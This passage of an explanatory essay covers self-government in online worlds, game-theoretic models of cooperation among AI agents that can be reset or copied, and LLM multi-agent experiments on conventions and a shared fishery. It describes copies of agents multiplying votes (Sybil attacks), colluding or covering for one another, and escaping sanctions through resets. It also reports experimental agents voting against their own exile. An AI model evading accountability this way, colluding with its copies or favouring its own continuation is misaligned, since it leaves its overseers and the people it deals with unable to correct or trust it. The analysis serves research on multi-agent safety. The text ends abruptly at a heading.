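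On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that they would once again make decisions with social effects. They had found it impossible to separate technical decisions from social ones, and they complained that disruptive players had made their working conditions intolerable. The players voted on whether to consent, which one opponent compared to consenting to the sunrise. They approved the change by 321 to 111, with 272 abstentions.

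The only real power the wizards left the players was to close LambdaMOO by a simple majority vote. In March 1997, 95 people voted to close it and 1,406 voted against. Turnout was more than double that of the vote on the wizards' return, so the players evidently cared more about keeping the world than about who governed it.

Mnookin blames the failure on constant conflict, which she thinks may be more than a society can bear. The voting rule was also partly to blame, because the proposed supreme court and the measure against virtual rape both had majority support but fell short of a threshold that the wizards had built into the system. Players might have made poor use of a court, but they never got to try one. A year after the wizards' announcement, the players had created no major new institution, and some were taking their complaints to a sympathetic wizard instead.

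### Safe lands and lawless suburbs

Ultima Online, a fantasy game that Origin Systems launched in 1997, had Habitat's problem with killing on a far larger scale. Outside the guarded towns, players could kill and rob one another almost at will. The company first tried to curb them through reputation and player justice. The game marked habitual killers so that others could recognise and attack them, and victims could offer bounties on their murderers. The killing continued, and in 2000 the company divided the game into two versions of the same land. Felucca kept the old dangers, while in Trammel the software blocked attacks on anyone who had not agreed to fight. Trammel thus extended to a whole world the protection that Habitat had given players only inside its city limits. Most players chose Trammel.

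The designers of The Sims Online went further and tried to prevent antisocial behaviour from the start. *Digital Dystopia* (Steen, Davies and colleagues, 2006) describes how they divided the land into private lots so that troublemakers would have no public places to harass people. An owner could throw out or ban any visitor, and an avatar trapped in a room could walk through the one blocking its way. Will Wright, the lead designer, hoped that players would also form local governments and hold elections, but he insisted that politics had to come "from the bottom up".

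The game opened in December 2002. Within about a year, news organisations were reporting mafias that practised extortion, swindlers who took newcomers' starting money, and self-declared governments struggling to keep order. The first mafias had formed while the game was still in testing. Its operator, Maxis, intervened lightly and haphazardly. Steen and colleagues partly blamed code inherited from an earlier single-player game, which left users only loosely attached to their avatars. That may be right, but another, simpler problem is that players can commit fraud and extortion through conversation, which an operator can hardly remove from a social world.

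### A duchy with its own courts

The Duchy of Wessex relied much less on its operator. It was a guild of role-players in Darkfall Online, a medieval fantasy game that opened in 2009, and it later spread to other games, including Life is Feudal. Its members collected taxes, paid soldiers, and ran a treasury, a legislature and a court with juries, none of which the game provided. King Manus, the guild's leader, said that this organisation helped it outcompete its rivals.

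An account from the Cambridge University Law Society and a later essay, *More Legal Systems Very Different from Ours*, describe the Duchy's law. They appear to be by the same writer, who drew on the guild's forum and on interviews with King Manus. The claim that the Duchy once had 5,000 taxpayers comes from the king.

In March 2014 the Duchy tried Faeran Stonewall for the murder of Zakiyya Ajam. The chief witness was Zakiyya, who had come back to life, as killed characters normally did, and brought screenshots of what Faeran said after the killing. In her defence, Faeran argued that Zakiyya had looked naked, but that one could never underestimate a naked mage. After five days the jury convicted Faeran of aggravated battery.

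Faeran had also complained that Zakiyya was not wearing the mark of his allegiance. Zakiyya replied that he had been away from the game for several months. *More Legal Systems Very Different from Ours* treats this as a new kind of legal excuse, the "newbie" defence, which a guild has to take seriously if it wants to keep its recruits. An AI agent could use the same defence each time it is reset.

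The Duchy's law code set a fine of 50 gold coins for a minor attack and 500 for manslaughter. More serious offenders harvested wheat, ran around a fixed perimeter or stood in the stocks while others pretended to throw rotten fruit at them. The heaviest penalty was execution followed by exile. Nothing in the game held anyone in the stocks. Convicts presumably stayed because they wanted to remain members and would have lost their rank, protection and friends by leaving.

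A banished player could open a new account. King Manus said the Duchy tracked players' network addresses to deal with this, but the essay's writer doubts that tracking would catch anyone who disguised their address.

The Duchy also could not enforce its law on outsiders. A rival guild called the Coalition of the Chillin' besieged the Duchy's castles in Darkfall and eventually destroyed it there. Meanwhile, the Duchy's taxpayers deserted, although its law forbade this. The Duchy survived elsewhere with far fewer members, but the Cambridge University Law Society account reports only one court case after 2014.

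### Five thousand Minecraft servers

People write about worlds like these because they make good stories. LambdaMOO had a notorious crime and a constitutional crisis, and Wessex had a king. Mnookin chose LambdaMOO from more than 350 text worlds on the Internet, most of which never held a vote. A world whose users quietly agree about manners is unlikely to make the news, so the famous cases may exaggerate how often users try to govern themselves and how badly it goes.

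In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), Frey and Sumner studied Minecraft communities without choosing them for their drama. Minecraft is a building game in which anyone can set up a server, a separate copy of the world with its own rules. The server's founder makes all the decisions by default and can add rules by installing small programs called plugins. One plugin gives players private storage to prevent theft, and another keeps a public history of every object.

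Over two years, their software contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day. They removed servers that were disconnected, lasted less than a month or did not report their rules in full. This left 5,216, and they excluded large professional servers. They measured a server's success by its core group, the users who came back at least once a week for four weeks running. They treated the maximum number of simultaneous players the founder allowed as the founder's target size. They also counted each server's rules and sorted them by type and by the problem they addressed, such as vandalism or a shortage of computing power.

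Most of these worlds were tiny. The median server allowed six players at once, had a core group of one and lasted eight weeks. Frey, in the blog post *Bringing big data to the science of community*, puts the failure rate at 19 in 20. He seems to count every server with a core group of four or fewer as a failure, even if its owner only wanted to play with three friends.

Servers meant for more players had more rules. Among the 1,837 servers with at least a minimal following, each additional rule was associated with a target size about 6 per cent larger, after controlling for factors such as the server's age. Having more rules was also associated with a larger core group of players, but only on servers meant for many players. Rules for managing computing power followed the same pattern.

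Rules that gave the administrator more power were the most common, and they became more common as servers grew. These rules had no significant relationship with the size of the core group on large or small servers, so the results don't support Frey and Sumner's conclusion that communities benefit from a strong administrator.

Frey and Sumner argue that good rules help to cause success, because a server could not keep a core group without first solving its resource problems. Their argument shows that successful servers solved those problems, but not that plugins were the solution. Frey and Sumner acknowledge that a growing community might instead lead its administrator to add rules, or that a charismatic leader might account for both the growth and the rules. The study also counted software rather than norms, so a server whose users all respected one another's houses would need no plugin against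 theft, and would appear to have less governance than a server that installed one because theft was common.

Even so, the study is the best available evidence on what is typical, and it found that founders typically ruled. In *Introducing Modpol* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2022), colleagues of Frey who were building governance software for online communities describe autocracy as the norm on Minecraft servers and ask whether it would remain so if players had different tools. That's a fair question, since the game gives the founder every power at the outset and the most popular plugins add to it.

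### Who held the code

| World | Who controlled the code | What users could do to an offender | What became of users' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMOO | The wizards, though users could program within limits | Gag, exclude or take to arbitration | Formally bound the wizards for about three years |
| Ultima Online | The company | Attack marked killers and offer bounties | The company created a safe land instead |
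| The Sims Online | The company | Ban from their own property | Rival mafias and self-declared governments |
| Duchy of Wessex | The game's company | Fine, shame or exile | Lasted for years, until a rival guild won |
| Minecraft servers | Usually the founder | Usually only what the founder allowed | Rarely a separate law to lose |

Wessex shows that user-made law can last for years without an operator's backing. Its members did not need that backing because their sanctions took away things they had created themselves, such as rank and good standing. In LambdaMOO, players depended on a wizard for any penalty that an offender could not ignore, so when the wizards changed their minds, the players had no way to hold them to their promise.

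Users do have one power over an operator, which is to leave. Frey and Sumner suggest that competition for players can push even an all-powerful administrator to govern well, because players can easily move to another Minecraft server and keep the same identity. LambdaMOO's players could have left too, but they would have lost their friends and everything they had built. An AI agent normally runs where its operator puts it, so it cannot put pressure on the operator by leaving.

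## What theory predicts when members can be copied or reset

People convicted in the Duchy of Wessex presumably accepted the stocks because they wanted to keep their place in the guild. Game theorists have a simple model of this kind of choice, and with a small change it also covers members whom an operator can reset or copy.

### Why the threat of punishment works

Suppose two people trade by post every week. Each can send the goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect). They get 3 points each if both send the goods and 1 each if both send empty boxes. If only one sends an empty box, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the flatmates faced over their bathroom.

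A self-interested trader cheats in a one-time trade, but has something to lose by cheating if both sides expect to keep trading. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) calls this the "shadow of the future". Even complete egoists have a reason to reciprocate if they don't know when the game will end. Axelrod's example is Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move, which requires remembering only one move.

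The arithmetic is simpler with a harsher strategy, in which each trader cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Let δ be the weight a trader gives to next week's points relative to this week's. It is below 1 because people are impatient and trading may end before then.

Cheating gains 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. From then on the cheater gets 1 point a week instead of 3, and this weekly loss of 2 points is worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. The threat deters cheating if this total is at least 2, so δ must be at least 0.5. In terms of the payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1).

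The calculation shows that cooperation can last once both traders expect it. If both expect empty boxes, they will go on sending those instead.

In a larger group the victim may never meet the cheat again, so other members have to do the punishing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a population whose members meet in random pairs. After each round some members leave and newcomers replace them, and everyone can look up how any name has behaved. If nobody can change names, a forgiving rule can sustain full cooperation. Members cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so an offender who accepts being cheated for one round returns to good standing. Provided nobody makes mistakes, this works as long as no more than half the members leave after each round. The chance of staying corresponds to δ, so the threshold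 is again 0.5, although the payoffs in this game are different.

### When the record disappears

Now suppose that an offender's record disappears with probability q in each round, because he has a new name or the others have lost their memories. Once it is gone, everyone treats him as a member in good standing.

1. Cheating still gains him 2 points at once.
2. In the next round he loses 2 points only if his record has survived, which has a probability of 1 − q. Seen from now, the expected loss is 2δ(1 − q).
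3. For him to lose 2 points in the round after that, the record must have survived twice, so the expected loss is 2δ²(1 − q)².
4. If *x* stands for δ(1 − q), all the losses add up to 2*x*/(1 − *x*).
5. This is at least 2 only if *x* is at least 0.5, so the condition for cooperation is δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

With δ at 0.9, 1 − q must be at least 5/9, so cooperation fails once q exceeds 4/9. At that limit, cooperation survives even though an offender can expect an average of only one and a quarter rounds of punishment. Less patient members need better records, and with δ at 0.6 the limit on q falls to one in six. Even if members care about the distant future as much as today, the threat of punishment fails once q exceeds one half.

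The condition is the same if a reset shuts down the offender instead of erasing its record. If an operator may shut down an agent after any round, the agent has less reason to care about later rewards for cooperating or punishment for cheating. An operator that starts a new agent under a new name for every job has in effect set q to 1.

### Who punishes the bystanders

Refusing to trade with a cheat is easy, but other sanctions take time or make enemies, so everyone would rather leave them to someone else. Axelrod explored this problem in 1986 with a computer model. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the model and ran it for far longer in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). The model's 20 agents gain and lose points as follows.

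| Event | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Breaking the norm | +3 |
| Another agent breaking the norm | −1 |
| Punishing a breach | −2 |
| Receiving that punishment | −9 |
| Punishing an agent that ignored a breach (metanorms game only) | −2 |
| Receiving that punishment (metanorms game only) | −9 |

Each agent has a boldness and a vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. When an agent has a chance to break the norm, it does so if its boldness is higher than the probability that any given other agent will see. An agent that sees a breach punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After four rounds, the highest scorers leave two offspring each and the lowest scorers leave none, with occasional mutations.

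Axelrod ran this norms game five times, for 100 generations each, and the runs ended in three different ways. He still concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Enforcers lose points when they punish, so they leave fewer offspring than neighbours who don't, and once enforcers are scarce, boldness becomes an advantage.

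Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires members to punish those who fail to punish breaches. In his metanorms game, an agent that saw a breach and did nothing risked a penalty, and the norm took hold in all five runs. Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed when they let the game continue.

The norm's success weakened it. When hardly anyone is bold, the few remaining breaches are those that other agents are very unlikely to see. An agent that sees one and doesn't punish it is just as unlikely to be caught. Lenient agents therefore do slightly better than vengeful ones, and vengefulness declines until boldness is advantageous again.

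The original result also depended on extreme payoffs. In a single round an agent could gain 3 points by breaking the norm and lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the penalty of metanorm punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered the smaller numbers more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who didn't grumble. When they instead raised the gain for breaking the norm from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent breaches meant more chances to catch the agents that ignored them.

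Axelrod's agents remember nothing about one another. They punish offenses when they see them, and punishment matters because it lowers the offender's score, which determines how many offspring it leaves. An operator that starts more copies of the agents that do well and retires the others selects in much the same way. Resets need not interrupt this selection, as long as the operator keeps the scores. But the operator would also select against enforcers unless it counted enforcement when judging how well an agent does.

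Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm collapsed more easily when the population could change a great deal in one generation. Replacing every copy of an AI model with a new version is about as large a change as a population can have. If the agents had not needed to enforce a norm for months, the replacement could erase their habit of enforcing it without anyone noticing. This is only a guess from an abstract model, but an operator could easily test it before replacing the agents.

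### 1. A reset offender learns nothing from a sanction

Five predictions about AI agents follow from this theory. The simplest is that resetting an offender erases the effect of punishing it. If the warehouse staff punish the careless refund agent by ignoring its requests for a day, and the operator resets it overnight, staff who still ignore it in the morning are punishing an agent that, as far as it can tell, has done nothing wrong.

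Deterrence depends on what an agent expects rather than on what it remembers. A driver who has never paid a speeding fine still slows down for a camera. An agent could likewise avoid a penalty it had only read about in its instructions, if the penalty affected something it cared about.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal systems are based on the assumption that threatening individuals personally can deter them. This assumption would not hold for groups of minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal. Penalties might then have to target the group's goals or whoever created the group.

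### 2. Reset witnesses carry no reputation

An offender's reputation is stored in other members' memories. Suppose that a share *w* of the partners he meets know his record and cheat him, while the rest trust him. If he cheats everybody, he gets 1 point from each partner who knows and 5 from each who doesn't, an average of 5 − 4*w* in every round after the first. Cooperating does at least as well as this only if δ*w* is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, at least five partners in nine must know his record.

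If the offender's partners are agents whose memories an operator clears every night, *w* falls to zero each morning, even if the offender remembers everything and has never changed his name. The reset agents have also forgotten how everyone else behaved, so they can judge whether enough others comply only from their weights and instructions.

A public record can replace witnesses' memories, so that a witness has to remember an offence only until it reports it. Friedman and Resnick's model includes such a record, and they mention the feedback that eBay's buyers and sellers leave for each other. But witnesses also need a reason to report. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave deserved negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting some in return. An agent about to lose its memory has less to fear from retaliation, but it also gains less from warning others.

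### 3. Cheap new names protect offenders and burden newcomers

Friedman and Resnick remark that changing one's identity in ordinary life may take a government's help and cosmetic surgery, while online it may take a few keystrokes. They give the example of a woman who won sympathy in an eating-disorder chat group with invented stories. After the members found out and chased her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and then another group. When last heard from, she was saying that she was dying of AIDS. The LambdaMOO player behind Mr. Bungle also returned under a new identity.

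The forgiving rule fails when members can change names freely, because a member can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating for good after anyone cheats. That works in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole group.

Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers must "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established members sometimes cheat them. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again, which gives members a reason to keep a name with a good reputation. Dues can be milder, as when a new eBay buyer has to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller posts the goods.

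This harms honest newcomers. If a tenth of a large population leaves after each round and mistakes are rare, established members must cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings under Friedman and Resnick's formula. The group then loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would earn it. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better when members can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes. Suspicion also put off some newcomers to an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies, which began checking that people really were such parents after a member called Kim deceived it.

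Dues take a larger share when members stay for a shorter time. If a quarter of members leave after each round, dues take about 14 per cent. If more than about 38 per cent leave, which makes the average stay less than three rounds, dues cannot deter cheating even if established members cheat newcomers at every meeting.

AI agents could well have such short stays. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) argues that economic pressure could lead operators to erase digital minds very often, because a copy of the newest version can take over immediately. An honest agent that received a new account at every restart would always be a newcomer, and would keep bearing the burdens placed on newcomers because of offences it had never committed.

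### 4. Copies multiply votes and complaints

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain more votes, complaints or influence than it is due. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which is about networks that store data on several computers so that no single hostile computer can destroy the data. This precaution fails if one computer is pretending to be all of them.

Douceur asked whether such a network could manage without a central authority to check identities. The network could set each applicant a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But a participant with ten times the power of the weakest honest member could pass as ten members. If the network tested applicants one after another, the same computer could pass any number of times. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because once enough false members are in, they can vouch for more.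 He concluded that a large network needs some authority to guarantee that each identity belongs to a different participant.

Elections have the same weakness. Anybody with another 217 characters to vote for LambdaMOO's failed measure against virtual rape could have made it law.

Douceur's solution isn't enough for AI agents. An authority could correctly confirm that twenty accounts belong to twenty separately running agents, but all twenty might be copies that one operator had started in order to win a vote. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves like this, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Perhaps people would have to share their voting power with their copies.

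Copying also makes complaints easy to multiply, even without dishonesty. If twenty copies of an agent report that a supplier lied to them, a reader may think there are twenty independent witnesses. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of invoice, all twenty copies are making the same mistake, and a group that bases its sanctions on the number of complaints would punish an innocent supplier.

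### 5. Copies act alike, so a norm may hold or fail everywhere at once

In the example of the flatmates, each wanted to clean the bathroom only if the other was more likely than not to do so. A copy has unusually good evidence of what the other copies will do, because if it is inclined to clean, they probably are too. The whole group may therefore keep to a standard without sanctions. It is less clear whether this is a norm, since the copies may simply share a habit that none of them would blame another for breaking.

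The same likeness makes failures more serious. Suppose each of twenty agents keeps a rule on nine occasions out of ten. If their lapses are independent, about two agents break the rule on a typical occasion, and the other eighteen can object or punish them. If the agents always act alike, all twenty break the rule together on one occasion in ten, and no agent is left to punish the breach. The average number of breaches is the same in both cases.

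Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use what worked against the whole "copy clan". In a human group, by contrast, somebody will usually see through a confidence trick that fools another member.

Real copies are rarely in exactly the same state, and after a day's work their running records will have little in common. Experiments are needed to show how alike the copies remain.

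### The case that copying helps

Copies may also have a reason to cooperate that strangers don't, because they are alike. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, against another that will make the same choice with probability *p*, whether that choice is to cooperate or defect. The agent's expected score is 3*p* if it cooperates (3 points with probability *p*, otherwise 0) and 5 − 4*p* if it defects (1 point with probability *p*, otherwise 5). Cooperation therefore has the higher expected score if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This reason to cooperate doesn't depend on memory or fear of punishment, because there is no second round.

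Lewis (1979) examined this reasoning in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a box that visibly contains $1,000. He will also get a million dollars, but only if somebody has predicted that he will leave the thousand behind. Lewis observed that a good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch. A fellow prisoner is a rough replica, so the two problems are the same. The replica needn't be very good. With these payoffs, the reasoning favours cooperation if the replica's choice matches the person's more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

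Lewis thought that the prisoner should defect, however alike the two might be. This is the position of causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about. Since one agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, defecting yields 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. On this view, an agent that cooperates has good reason to expect that its copy did so too, but it still gets fewer points than it would have by defecting.

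Leslie (1991) complained that Lewis did not accept where his own arguments led. Leslie imagined having a perfect double in another half of the universe. If he wanted a bird killed there, he had only to throw a stone here, because his double would be certain to throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as true causation for getting things done. Badici defends Lewis's comparison of the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem against Bermúdez's objection that a prisoner faces another decision-maker, while the person in Newcomb's problem does not.

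*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) argues that causal decision theorists are right about a single game and their opponents are right about one that repeats indefinitely. This is a problem for agents that can be reset, because resets can turn a long relationship into a series of single games, in which a causal decision theorist advises defection.

Forecasting what agents will do doesn't require settling the philosophical question. It depends on how a given model reasons, or on what its training has disposed it to do without much reasoning. It also depends on whether *p* is really high, which is easy to misjudge because copies can agree often without one's choice being evidence of the other's. Two agents that each independently cooperate 90 per cent of the time will make the same choice in 82 per cent of games, well above 5/7. But if one of them defects, the other is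 still 90 per cent likely to cooperate, so the defector can expect 4.6 points, against 2.7 for cooperating.

Cooperation between copies may also harm others. Bostrom and Shulman list illegal price-fixing among the things that better coordination could make easier. If a shop's staff expect its agents to report one another's mistakes, that norm would be harder to maintain among copies that cover for one another out of loyalty.

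### Programs that read each other

Copies can also cooperate without a shared history by inspecting each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two players who each give a computer a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other before it chooses. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects if not. The programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1 point instead of 3, so neither has a reason to switch.

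A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because here a player's choice of program affects what the other program does. The threat of punishment remains, but it takes effect within a single game, so nobody has to remember an offence.

Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. Many of these outcomes are very unfair. For example, a group of programs could hold one player to that minimum indefinitely, and the player would gain nothing by submitting a different program.

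Testing for an exact copy is also fragile, since two programs that differ by one comma would defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used mathematical logic to design programs that act on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. These programs can cooperate with opponents that have different code, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

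Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program, which usually simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

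AI agents fit all these schemes poorly at present. Nobody knows how to prove what an agent will do next from its weights, instructions and running record. Even two agents with identical weights may have instructions to work against each other. The schemes also need a guarantee that the program shown is the one running. The computer provides this in Tennenholtz's model, but the operator would have to provide it for AI agents.

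### How different people really are

A fair comparison between forgetful agents and people has to allow for human forgetting too. People move away, lose interest and misremember who did what. Some of Habitat's expelled users came back under other names, and any user could have invented extra personae. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) acknowledge that people can escape a bad opinion online by changing their pseudonym or using a different one for each audience, but argue that the desire for esteem still disciplines them because a pseudonym can also earn a good reputation.

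An agent with a complete log and a permanent account may have a much better record of its promises than any colleague. For both people and agents, q lies between 0 and 1, and cooperation depends on whether it is above or below the limit.

| Difference | Degree or kind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Degree | People forget gradually; an agent may forget everything or nothing |
| Short membership | Degree | People leave too, though rarely after every job |
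| New names | Degree | Online, they are cheap for both |
| Acting alike | Degree | People are rough replicas of one another; copies can be nearly exact |
| Extra votes | Kind | A person's extra accounts are false identities; an agent's copies really exist |
| Control of memory | Kind | An operator can decide what an agent remembers |
| A shared past | Kind | Several agents can remember doing the same thing |

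Control of memory matters most for sanctions. The calculation with q assumed that records disappear at random, but an operator can choose when they disappear. It could keep an agent's memory and name while the agent behaved well and replace both as soon as others tried to punish it. An operator that profited from the agent's cheating would have a strong reason to do this. People sometimes lose their memories through illness or injury, but an employer can't time the loss to help an employee avoid punishment.

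People have never had to decide who is responsible for an offence when several agents share the offender's past. Suppose an agent breaks a promise and its operator then makes nineteen copies, memory included. All twenty remember breaking the promise. Punishing only one leaves nineteen unpunished, while punishing all of them multiplies the penalty by twenty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related agents might share responsibilities and a reputation, just as society holds a person responsible for what their earlier self did. That would be reasonable for copies made after the offence, but it is harder to justify for a copy made the day before, because that copy had no part in it.

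Memory files can lower q, but they don't affect δ, the weight a member puts on the future. The theory assumes that members care what will happen to them next month, as most people do. An agent whose only aim is to finish today's job may not care what happens to it tomorrow. The threat of losing next week's trade would have no effect on such an agent, even if its operator gave it a perfect memory and a permanent name.

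## Experiments on conventions, shared resources and the spread of cheating

The predictions about copying and resetting depend on how real AI agents respond to records, rewards and penalties. Researchers can study this more easily in agents than in people, because they can start hundreds of agents from one model, choose what each one remembers, and replay a situation with one detail changed. Nearly all their experiments use large language models, the text-producing models behind most current AI agents.

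### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents could form a convention without anyone in charge. They used the naming game, in which software repeatedly picks two members of a group at random and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. The group had 24 agents, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, including both players' choices and its own score. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and offered no reward for group-wide agreement.

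Groups running on each of the four models tested settled on a single letter. Groups on three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents took about as long as groups of 24. The shared letter is a convention in the strict sense, because any letter would have worked and no agent had to punish another.

The convention also lasted far longer than any agent's memory, which held only its last five meetings, because its partners kept using the same letter. In tests of one model, Llama 3.1, with only two letters, Q and M, an agent with no memory chose each about half the time. It nearly always repeated a letter that had matched its partner's, and it switched 97 per cent of the time after a mismatch. These results suggest that a single agent that lost its memory in a settled group would usually adopt the convention after at most one failed meeting. If the operator reset every agent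 at once, none would have a settled partner to learn from.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. The bias appeared once the agents had a little history. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. These differences accumulated as agents met others who already favoured M.

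In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined how the bias changes as a group grows. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then used the results to simulate groups too large to run directly. The same word won more often in larger groups, and above a certain size it won every time the group reached agreement. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

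These groups consisted entirely of copies, whose shared leanings reinforced one another. If a small group lost all its memories, it might settle on a different word the second time, as a human group might. A very large group of copies would probably return to the same word, because chance events in its history hardly matter. An operator would not learn which word that was by testing a single copy.

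Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn settled conventions by introducing agents that always used the other letter. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority succeeded once it made up about 25 per cent of the group. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the minority had to displace. One Llama 3.1 group abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure.

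This result is relevant to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker controls many identities. Even in the most resistant group, the attacker would need only two stubborn agents for every ordinary one. An attacker who would struggle to recruit that many people could start that many copies of an agent without difficulty.

### A fishery with written laws

Sharing a limited resource is harder than agreeing on a letter, because each participant gains by taking more than its share. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents fish from a shared lake and ruin it if they take too much. Later studies added elected leaders, sanctions and reputations, but the researchers chose or limited these institutions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let the agents write their own laws.

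Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five agents and lasts up to 12 rounds. After each round's fishing, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. The agents then hold a discussion and propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the world and reports the effects, and the agents vote. Any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, transfer savings or exile a member.

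A community succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exile did not count as starvation.

| State of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Catch five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models. With plenty of fish, 30 communities succeeded when they could make laws and 21 when they could only talk. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive across the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Self-government may well have helped, but 40 runs are too few to be sure. When fish were scarce, self-government made no detectable difference to success.

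In the fatal version, the lake can eventually feed only four agents (28 divided by seven), and exiling one agent early enough could save the others. Across all three versions, about 17 per cent of the agents' proposals would have exiled a named agent, but voters passed only 1.6 per cent of those. Many were also harsher than necessary. Of the 118 such proposals in the fatal version, 91 would have exiled two or more agents at once, and only one of these passed.

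A treasury of 100 units that the agents could distribute by law raised success in the fatal version from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at greater length before acting raised success by the same amount, but all eleven of those successes involved removing at least one agent. Giving one agent the power to pass laws on its own raised success to only 15 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

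Rehm then put versions of one exile law to agents in about 2,400 separate ballots. When the law applied immediately and the ballot named the victim, 8 per cent approved, compared with 55 per cent when it applied only in a later round and the ballot therefore listed no effects. Two-thirds of those who saw the postponed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Showing agents the full code lowered approval of both versions, but the gap between them remained wide.

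The versions are not quite the same law, since a voter could reasonably prefer a later exile to an immediate one. Postponing the exile seems to have mattered more than leaving out the name. Approval of an immediate exile was still only 15 per cent when the ballot gave just the number of victims. But naming the victim of a postponed exile lowered approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, and by 6 if it was someone else.

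Each community seems to have run on a single model, so these agents were voting on whether to exile copies of themselves. By default, Rehm's agents did not show the self-sacrifice that Bostrom and Shulman had imagined. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to support their own proposals when the trial run showed that they themselves would be exiled. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the proposal would exile another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it would exile them.

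Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions could change how they voted. Without it, agents on the fatal lake accepted their own removal in 34 per cent of ballots. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and advice to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. An operator supplies instructions to every new agent, so a sentence like this could apply to all the copies and remain in place after every reset.

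The laws should also survive resets, because they are part of the world's software. If an operator cleared all five memories between rounds, a catch limit would still apply. The limit works like the lock on the church door in Habitat, except that Rehm's agents could add it themselves.

### How a cheat spreads

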